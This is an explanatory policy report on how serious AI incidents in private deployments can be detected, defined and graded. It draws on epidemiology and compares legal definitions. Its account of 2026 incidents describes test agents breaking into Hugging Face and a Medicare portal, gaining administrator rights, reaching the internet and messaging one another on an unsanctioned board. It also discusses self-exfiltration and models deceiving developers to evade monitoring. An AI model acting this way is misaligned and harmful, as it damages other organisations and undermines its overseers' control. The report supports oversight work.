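# Detecting serious AI incidents in private deployments through sentinel reporting and sampling

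## What makes serious AI incidents hard to see?

Companies, public bodies and private individuals use AI systems for work that can hurt people when it goes wrong, such as screening job applicants, drafting court filings or running code on live computer networks. Much of this use is private deployment, meaning that neither the public nor a regulator can see the inputs, outputs or effects. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Statutes define "serious" incidents differently. Incident detection means finding out that such events have happened, and roughly how many. Public health, patient safety and aviation have worked on the same problem for decades, and proposals for AI borrow heavily from them.

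A harm can be real and repeated without appearing in any record that an outsider can read. For example, forty firms might use a hiring tool, built on a language model, that marks down applicants with certain surnames. A rejected applicant gets a polite refusal and has no reason to suspect software. The firms see shortlists that look fine. The company that trained the model has at most a stream of requests about CVs, with no record of who got the job. This could continue for years without anyone hiding anything. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes the more general point that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform once in use, and that policymakers and the public cannot get access to it.

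### Four kinds of private deployment

Developers, the organisations that train AI models, also use and test them internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how models write a company's code, analyse its experiments and help to build their successors. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let a system change code or launch training runs. Users, journalists and competitors can reveal problems with a public product, but internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper also point out that regulators often cannot demand information from a company until they know that a statute covers it, which they cannot tell without that information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends, among other things, that developers report on a regular schedule.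 If they describe internal use only when they release a model, they may leave out work tied to no release, such as continuing research and evaluation.

Other firms send requests to a developer's model through an application programming interface (API), and how long anyone keeps a copy depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, according to its November 2026 documentation. Approved customers can keep their content out of those logs under an option called Zero Data Retention, but they are then responsible for moderation and any legally required reporting. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement, under which the company stores neither prompts nor answers after returning the response.

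Zero retention can still allow some records and automated checks. Anthropic may keep content flagged by its automated systems for up to two years, and even where it keeps no content, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort traffic for signs of misuse. OpenAI offers a variant that runs automated safety checks while preserving zero retention. These checks mainly enforce usage policies, so they would probably miss a bookkeeping system that quietly corrupts its owner's accounts, since that breaks no such policy. Anthropic's documentation also required 30 days' retention for four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1), but a trade-press article, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company gave way to business customers on this. The conflict between these accounts is unresolved.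 When a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data and any retained records stay there, so Anthropic may hold nothing.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download a copy and run it on a private machine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that these developers may be ill-equipped to track what their models do after release. It suggests looking to distribution channels, since a site that hosts models can count downloads and a company that runs them for others can count queries or users. But a download count is weak evidence of how a model is used, because one copy may sit unused on a laptop while another handles every admission at a hospital.

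Consumer conversations with a chatbot often leave much fuller records. Anthropic's zero-retention terms, for instance, do not extend to its consumer plans. But only the user and the provider can read these records. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, mention that some providers scan chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. They also warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, which is a serious drawback of giving a regulator access. Even with access, a regulator could not always tell whether harm occurred. A transcript in which a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug, for example, does not show whether anyone took it.

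Stein and Dunlop sort the information that a monitor would want into who uses a model, how they use it and what harm follows, and they find it scattered among hosts, application providers, users and the people affected. Even developers have only part of it. For the four kinds of private deployment, with "deployer" meaning whoever puts the system to use, the division comes out roughly like this:

| Deployment | Developer | Deployer | Victim | Regulator |
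|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal use and testing | Whatever it chooses to log | The same organisation | Effects that reach the outside world | What the developer discloses |
| Firm using a provider that keeps few or no records | Traffic in passing; flagged content and classifier results | Its own logs and business results | The outcome, often without knowing that AI played a part | Little unless someone reports |
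| Downloaded model on private machines | At most, download counts | Whatever it chooses to log | The outcome, often without knowing that AI played a part | Little unless someone reports |
| Consumer conversation | The conversation, but not what followed | The user's own conversation and what followed | The outcome; the victim may be the user | Little unless someone reports |

A deployer is often best placed to see both the system and the damage, but may also have the most to lose by sharing what it knows. In a consumer conversation, the person best placed to see the incident may be the one who was harmed, and they may be unable to report anything.

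### How public health looks for cases

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, since most sick people never come near a health department. Their simplest method is passive surveillance, or waiting for others to send in reports. In active surveillance, they look for cases by a set procedure. The CDC, the US public-health agency, compares the two in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems. Vermont's passive system received unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases. For its active system, a health department employee telephoned a random sample of medical practices every week to ask about cases. In Kentucky in 1983, active surveillance for hepatitis A found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more. It cost about $4,300 in staff time and telephone bills. In another comparison that the CDC cites,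 active surveillance raised the share of cases found but did not make reports more timely.

Telephoning everyone is expensive, so health agencies often rely on sentinel sites. A sentinel site is a chosen place that looks for cases systematically and reports regularly, even when it finds none. For example, a family practice might count its influenza patients each week and send in the number. Reporting zeros distinguishes a week when the practice found no cases from a week when nobody looked. Hall, Correa and colleagues, in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, recommend the method where no national system exists or a large survey would cost too much. They also note that the data do not represent the whole country and that sentinel sites miss cases elsewhere.

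A sentinel event is one that signals a problem so strongly that a single occurrence calls for an investigation. For example, a hospital that sends a newborn home with the wrong family investigates after the first case. The term is distinct from sentinel reporting, despite the similar name.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, which is the amount of contact, or for AI the amount of use, during which harm could have occurred. Exposure is the denominator of an incident rate. Ten cases of measles, for example, are a much higher rate in a village of 200 than in a city of two million. The CDC notes that health agencies often take their denominators from a separate source, such as the census. There is no census of AI deployments, so a regulator who learns of ten incidents with an AI system will usually not know whether they arose from a thousand uses or a billion.

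A detection method's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. In a town of 1,000 where 100 people have an infection, a test might detect 90 of them and clear 855 of the 900 healthy people. Its sensitivity is then 90% and its specificity 95%. It flags 135 people, of whom 90 are infected, so its positive predictive value is 67%. If only 10 people in the town were infected, the same test would flag about 9 of them along with about 50 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop to roughly 15%. Likewise, if serious AI incidents are rare among the records a screen searches, even an accurate method will mostly produce false alarms, and someone has to investigate them.

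### The detection chain

According to the CDC, the sensitivity of a reporting system depends on whether cases come to the attention of an institution that reports, whether someone there identifies them correctly, and whether that person sends the report. Carried over to AI, this gives a chain of probabilities:

expected reports = true cases × P(noticed) × P(traced to AI) × P(reported)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. P(noticed) is the chance that anyone realises harm has occurred. A slightly biased shortlist is harder to notice than a crashed server. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an organisation can report an event accurately only if it can monitor for it.

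P(traced to AI) is the chance that someone who has noticed the harm connects it with an AI system. Victims often do not know that an AI system was involved, and the records that would show this may not last. The CDC describes a study of Shigella, a bacterial gut infection, in which the typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the patient to infect others and for those people to pass it on. If a firm takes two months to find an error in its accounts, a provider's 30-day log will normally be gone, and investigators must rely on whatever records the firm kept.

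P(reported) is the chance that a person who knows of the harm and its cause reports it to the body that counts incidents. A legal duty to report does not raise this chance to 1. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even when reporting is mandatory, for example with adverse reactions to vaccines.

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 firms run the same AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, and 10 of them suffer a serious incident in one year. P(noticed) is 0.6, P(traced to AI) is 0.5 and P(reported) is 0.2. None of these values looks implausibly low, but their product is 0.06, so the regulator should expect 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 reports. If each incident is reported independently of the others, the chance of no report is 0.94^10, or about 54%. The chance of exactly one report is about 34%, and the regulator could easily dismiss a single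 report as a freak accident at a badly run firm.

A year without genuine reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. The regulator would certainly receive none if there were no incidents, but it would still receive none 54% of the time if there were ten. Such a year is thus less than twice as likely with no incidents as with ten.

The multiplication also limits what any single reform can do. Suppose a new law raised P(reported) from 0.2 to 1. Expected reports would rise from 0.6 to 3, and the chance of no reports at all would fall below 3%. But seven of the ten incidents would still go unreported on average, because nobody noticed them or nobody connected them with the agent. The rise in reports would also look like a fivefold increase in harm to anyone who did not know about the law.

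The 54% chance of receiving no reports is somewhat optimistic, since firms that run the same agent may share a provider and its retention settings. If the records needed for tracing are equally likely to survive at all ten firms or at none, the expected number of reports is still 0.6, but the chance of receiving none rises to about 64%.

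## What should count as a serious AI incident?

The detection chain starts from the number of true cases, which depends on what counts as a case. Before counting, epidemiologists set a case definition, which is a fixed set of criteria for deciding whether to count an event. The legal definitions of a serious AI incident work differently, and they conflict on some fairly ordinary examples.

### How epidemiologists define a case

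Suppose guests fall ill after a wedding dinner. Investigators might count as a case anyone who attended (person) at a named hotel (place) and had vomiting or diarrhoea (clinical criteria) within three days (time). They would normally leave out the suspected cause, such as eating the chicken. If they counted only people who ate the chicken, they could not find out that the salad was the real cause, because every case would have eaten chicken.

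Most case definitions also have grades. A suspected case at the wedding has the symptoms. A probable case also has supporting evidence, such as having shared a dish with a patient who tested positive. A confirmed case has a laboratory result, such as salmonella grown from a stool sample. Investigators can act on suspected cases on the first day and regrade them as results come in.

A broad definition finds more of the true cases but also lets in more false ones. Suppose 40 of 200 guests at a catered party caught salmonella. Counting every stomach upset might catch 38 of them, along with 24 people who had drunk too much, so 39% of the 62 cases would be false. Counting only positive laboratory tests might find just 22 cases, because many sick guests never provided a sample, but all 22 would be true. The broad count is better for finding people who need treatment, and the narrow one for deciding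 whether to sue the caterer.

A change in the definition of a disease can also look like a change in the disease itself. In 1993 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS, mainly by adding people with very low counts of a type of immune cell. Reported US cases more than doubled from the year before, although the epidemic had not doubled.

### What the existing texts count

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes near misses, and they do not claim that it is usable in practice.

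The European Union's AI Act has the most influential legal definition. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

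DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU AI Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A separate provision, *Article 73*, imposes the duty to report only on providers of "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* explains that these are safety-related parts of regulated products, and AI systems intended for eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

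The Act distinguishes AI models, which are essentially sets of weights, from AI systems, which are particular products built around them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, but the Act defines the term only for systems, a mismatch Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch describe in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, partly fills the gap. Its categories, as listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, largely follow Article 3(49), but they add serious cybersecurity breaches and make clear that harm to health can be mental.

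California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of a model, but these count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

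According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use an identical definition. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader and included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act into line with California's.

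The OECD published non-binding definitions in 2024. It defines an "AI incident" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm. A "serious AI incident" has outcomes much like those in Article 3(49), with harm to communities added. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so, which includes both near misses and dangerous conditions in which nothing has happened yet. Wei and Heim use "hazard" only for the dangerous conditions, so figures for "hazards" from different databases may not be comparable.

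| Text | Applies to | What must happen | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | AI systems; the Article 73 duty covers only high-risk ones | One of four outcomes, caused directly or indirectly | No |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models, if the developer signs | Similar outcomes, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Injury, mass harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Only through the deception category |
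| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | Same as California | Same as California |
| OECD definitions | One or more AI systems of any kind | Harm for an incident; serious harm for a serious incident | Yes, as hazards |

### Three test events

Three examples show the differences. In the first, an agent built on a leading model is working on a routine task when it enters another company's server and copies some files, but nobody is hurt. In the second, a consumer chatbot built on a similar model spends several weeks encouraging a user to harm herself, and she eventually injures herself badly. In the third, rival petrol stations use pricing agents from different suppliers. The agents learn to respond to one another and prices rise, although the stations have made no agreement.

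| Text | Agent enters a server | Chatbot encourages self-harm | Pricing agents raise prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes, but Article 73 probably does not oblige anyone to report it | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, if the breach is "serious" | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | No |
| OECD definitions | At least a hazard | Serious incident | Arguable |

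Under Article 3(49), the intrusion would have to count as serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI article points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude copied files. If the files held personal data, a regulator might instead treat the intrusion as a breach of fundamental rights.

The code's "serious cybersecurity breach" is a better fit, but lawyers could dispute it. The Commission's guidelines describe breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean only attacks on the model. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the category also covers attacks by the model, because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example. A model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment is itself the attacker. This reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on it, and neither the code nor the guidelines are binding.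 It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that its developer uses only internally.

This uncertainty has already affected what regulators receive. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But it filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a software package registry, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

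Arnold and Llerena apply the American definition to the Hugging Face case. Only the deception category could fit, and they are unsure whether the case meets any given part of it. The agents got round restrictions, but it was unclear whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI. The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking skills, though not an attack on a real company. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the event fell far short of mass injury. The same reasoning would probably exclude the routine-task agent in the example.

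A narrow definition spares developers from reporting every odd action by an agent and keeps the regulator from receiving more reports than it can handle. But a regulator would almost certainly learn about an event that killed 50 people without a reporting system. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot judge whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by grading a case as "suspected" based only on what people can observe at the beginning.

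The chatbot case meets the definition in Article 3(49) fairly easily, because it involves serious harm to health and the causal link can be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes an example from the Commission's draft in which an AI system produces a wrong medical analysis and a clinician then makes the decision that hurts the patient. That incident would be reportable, and a user acting on a chatbot's encouragement seems similar. But a general-purpose chatbot is usually outside the eight high-risk areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among banned practices, so the chatbot's provider might be breaking the law without having a duty to report the injury under Article 73.

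The injury would count under the code if the developer of the underlying model were a signatory. It would not count under SB 53, because one injured user is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm and the developer has not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. If the user had stopped talking to the chatbot and had not hurt herself, only the OECD's hazard category would clearly include the event.

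Harm from pricing agents fails most of the tests because a great many people each lose a small amount of money. Even an overcharge of more than $1 billion would fall outside SB 53, which limits catastrophic risks to certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make weapons, committing cyberattacks or theft, and escaping control. The OECD's wording covers several systems acting together, but it is debatable whether higher petrol prices count as "harm to communities".

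According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance treats a discriminatory AI selection procedure as reportable. The biased hiring tool used by forty firms would therefore probably count as a serious incident, even though an agent that broke into all forty firms might not.

### Several systems, many small events

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft Article 73 guidance mainly for assuming that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. Its examples include Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Another is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its operation into tasks that each looked harmless to the model carrying them out.

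The draft is a little more flexible than this criticism suggests. If an indirect link is enough, a system can be one of several causes. "Unexpected behaviours" can also count as an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Under the separate code of practice, developers may group similar incidents into one report. But each incident must be serious enough to report on its own, so grouping doesn't help with small harms that are serious only when added together.

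The fuel example is the hardest case. Each agent may be working exactly as its supplier intended, so there may be no malfunction to report, and no supplier can see the other agents. Economists who studied the German market had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they had to infer which ones did from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. A workable case definition would probably have to use the local market as its unit, with criteria such as a sustained rise in margins that costs do not explain.

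Guidance can only partly fix this problem, because Article 3(49) itself refers to "an AI system" in the singular. Legislators would answer most of the criticism if they adopted the OECD's phrases "one or more AI systems" and "series of events". It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has changed its guidance in response. The European Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the draft on 30 May 2026.

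### How sure must anyone be that AI was the cause?

All of these definitions include the suspected cause, which the wedding investigators deliberately left out. Including it is hard to avoid, since an AI incident has to involve AI. But it means an investigator has to judge the cause as well as the harm, and the cause often takes much longer to establish.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. If a patient develops a rash after taking a medicine, the cause may be the medicine, an infection or a new soap. Many regulators use a six-category scale developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which runs the WHO's international drug-monitoring programme. The last column below is a suggested translation for AI.

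| Category | Drug reaction | Equivalent evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it is a recognised and specific effect, and it fades after the patient stops the drug; if necessary, a repeat dose brings it back | Complete logs, a known model version and no other explanation; replaying the task reproduces the harmful action, and replaying it without the suspected model does not |
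| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping; no repeat dose is necessary | Logs connect the system's action to the harm, and investigators have checked other causes; no replay |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the reaction | The system was running at the right time, but a person or another program could have done it |
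| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations | Logs show that the system acted after the harm began, or on different records |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it | The provider holds relevant logs but has not handed them over |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The provider deleted the logs before anyone asked |

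The last two categories, conditional and unassessable, are particularly useful for private deployments. An investigator cannot reach a conclusion in either case, but a legal request may be enough to resolve a conditional case, while an unassessable one can never be resolved. If a regulator recorded both as "no link found", short retention periods would make deployments look safer.

Stopping a drug is a rough test of what would have happened without it. Giving the drug again, which doctors call a rechallenge, tests what happens when the suspected cause returns. AI investigators can repeat such tests many times, because rerunning software doesn't endanger a patient. Suppose they replay an agent's task 100 times in a copy of the original environment, and the agent breaks into the neighbouring system 30 times, but only once with an older version of the model. This would be strong evidence that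 the change of model mattered. But a fair replay requires the full inputs, the same tools and the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. A single replay proves little either way, because the same model can respond differently to identical inputs.

In the case of the woman who harmed herself, investigators could rerun the conversation and show that the chatbot reliably encourages self-harm, but they could not show what she would have done without it. Her messages might make the link probable, for example if she described following the chatbot's instructions. Otherwise, most such cases would stay at "possible" because self-harm has so many other causes. In the petrol station case, investigators could switch off the agents in some towns for a month and compare prices with towns where the agents kept running.

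Article 73 of the EU AI Act already has a rough version of this scale. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and if someone has died, a suspicion is enough. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes, which helps keep a replay possible. Reports under the code must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A later report could therefore move a case from one category to another.

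According to the Uppsala centre's own guidance, causality grades can reduce disagreement between assessors, but they cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. The grade "probable" does not correspond to a specific probability, so multiplying the number of probable cases by 0.8 would not give a valid estimate of how many the drug caused.

### A worked definition for unauthorised access by an agent

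This definition of unauthorized access is an illustration, not an existing standard. It covers any AI agent, whether or not its developer has released the model (person). The agent must access a system whose owner has not permitted it, or a part of the deployer's own network that the agent's instructions or controls put off limits (place). Access means reading or copying non-public data, changing anything, running code or using someone's login (criteria). The event counts toward the month when the access began, even if nobody discovers it until a year later (time).

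An agent's unauthorized entry into someone else's system counts as an incident even if the agent damages nothing, because the owner has lost control over who is inside the system and must pay to find out what happened. A near miss is an attempt at entry that fails, or an escape from a restricted environment that stops before the agent enters anyone else's system. An attack on a simulated company inside a sealed test is neither an incident nor a near miss, because no real system was in danger, though it may reveal a hazard in Wei and Heim's sense.

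| Grade | Entry (incident) | Failed attempt or escape (near miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Signs of entry without permission, plus a sign of an agent, such as actions too fast for a person | Signs of an attempt or escape, plus a sign of an agent |
| Probable | Logs from either side establish the entry, an account or network address links it to a particular agent, and a human intruder or ordinary malware is a worse explanation | Logs from either side establish the attempt or escape, with the same link to an agent |
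| Confirmed | The agent's log contains the commands, the owner's log contains their effects, and the records identify the model version | The agent's log contains the attempt or escape, another record shows what stopped it, and the records identify the model version |

The grade describes how good the evidence is, so severity should be recorded separately. An incident could be serious if the agent gained administrator rights, copied personal or secret data, changed or ran code, or bypassed a control meant to contain it. Investigators can observe all of these without predicting catastrophe. They should also record whether a person told the agent to break in, but whether the event counts should not depend on this, because they often will not know at first.

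The definition also needs a counting unit. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which could be counted as 700 incidents or one. Here, one case is one continuous episode affecting one organisation, and the number of agents is recorded with it. An agent that enters five companies in an afternoon therefore produces five cases.

For example, a haulage firm tells its AI accounts agent to find some missing invoices. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's billing system at 3 a.m. and downloads forty invoices in nine seconds. The case is suspected when the supplier notices the odd login. It becomes probable when the supplier traces the network address to the haulage firm's agent service and finds no sign of another intruder. It is confirmed when the haulage firm hands over the agent's log, which shows the commands and the model version.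 The incident is also serious if the invoices contain personal or secret data.

If the password had expired, this would have been a near miss. The supplier's records would have shown a single failed login, which is common, and the only clear evidence would have been in the agent's log. Outsiders are therefore likely to overlook most near misses of this kind, even when the definition includes them.

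If the haulage firm had kept no log, the incident would have stayed at "probable" forever. A regulator that published only confirmed cases would make firms with poor records look safer than firms with good ones. It would do better to publish the three grades separately, along with the number of cases it could not upgrade because records were missing.

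## How did the serious incidents of 2026 come to light?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These intrusions were incidents under the worked definition above, and the tests were private deployments. The public learned of the intrusions by several routes, after delays of five days to several months.

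### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July while taking a test of hacking skill. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence because the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes.

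Hugging Face noticed the harm and traced it to AI within five days, but could not trace it to a particular developer without OpenAI's records. OpenAI did not yet know it had a reason to search them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research network on 19 July. Responders at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's host names and the same outside account. Once the two companies compared records, they made the connection within a day, and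 OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

OpenAI's live monitoring had not detected the attack on Hugging Face. The activity that triggered the alert of 19 July was aimed at OpenAI's own infrastructure, played no part in the attack and came six days after it had ended. Even without the alert, OpenAI would probably have found out about the attack, because its host name was in Hugging Face's records, but it might have taken longer.

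The same monitoring had produced earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June responders linked a security tool's alert to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software repository. OpenAI took the repository offline, made some changes and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the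 early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Staff saw the events but treated them as a problem within a test. A written case definition might have helped. Under the worked definition, the repository takeover was already a serious incident, because the agents had gained administrator rights in a part of OpenAI's own network that they were not allowed to access.

These alerts look more significant in hindsight than they did at the time. A test of hacking skill is bound to set off security tools, so the on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the alerts. If most such alerts are false alarms, people learn to dismiss them.

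OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer it uses in its commercial products on a set of runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, which is encouraging evidence of its sensitivity, at least for behaviour of this kind. But OpenAI chose runs in which something had gone wrong, so the result cannot show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise across millions of ordinary runs. The reviewer also wasn't operating in the research environment where the incident took place.

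METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), which excluded all the warnings in May, June and early July. The public account of what OpenAI's staff saw in those weeks therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

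### The Medicare breach came from a search of old logs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to check earlier training and evaluation runs for signs that its models had affected other organisations. In mid-August it found activity on four Australian government websites, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The most serious case involved Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into a Medicare statistics portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote some files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

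The Australian government had not noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he also said the portal had clearly been telling the agent "no", so the government's systems may have shown signs of unusual activity too.

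The government's rapid review has not cleared this up for the public because the government released its 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Much of the detailed chronology comes instead from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. In the table below, the dates when Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and first contacted OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

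| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Signals Directorate | 88 |
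| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI notified the government 83 days after the breach, counting in a single time zone. The often-cited figure of 84 days combines the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.

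The longest part of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, and the public found out 14 days after that. A strict notification deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, but only earlier detection, by OpenAI or the agency, could have shortened the 54.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Checking was reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but the resulting notice was still unreliable. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, whereas the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,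 told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Information also moved slowly within each organisation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. The email was the government's first formal notice. This does not prove that Altman withheld anything, because a record made by the security team may not have reached him.

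OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. The email reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff first checked whether it was real. The wording may have slowed them down, because agencies routinely receive tips about possible weaknesses, but this message also disclosed that an intruder had already been inside.

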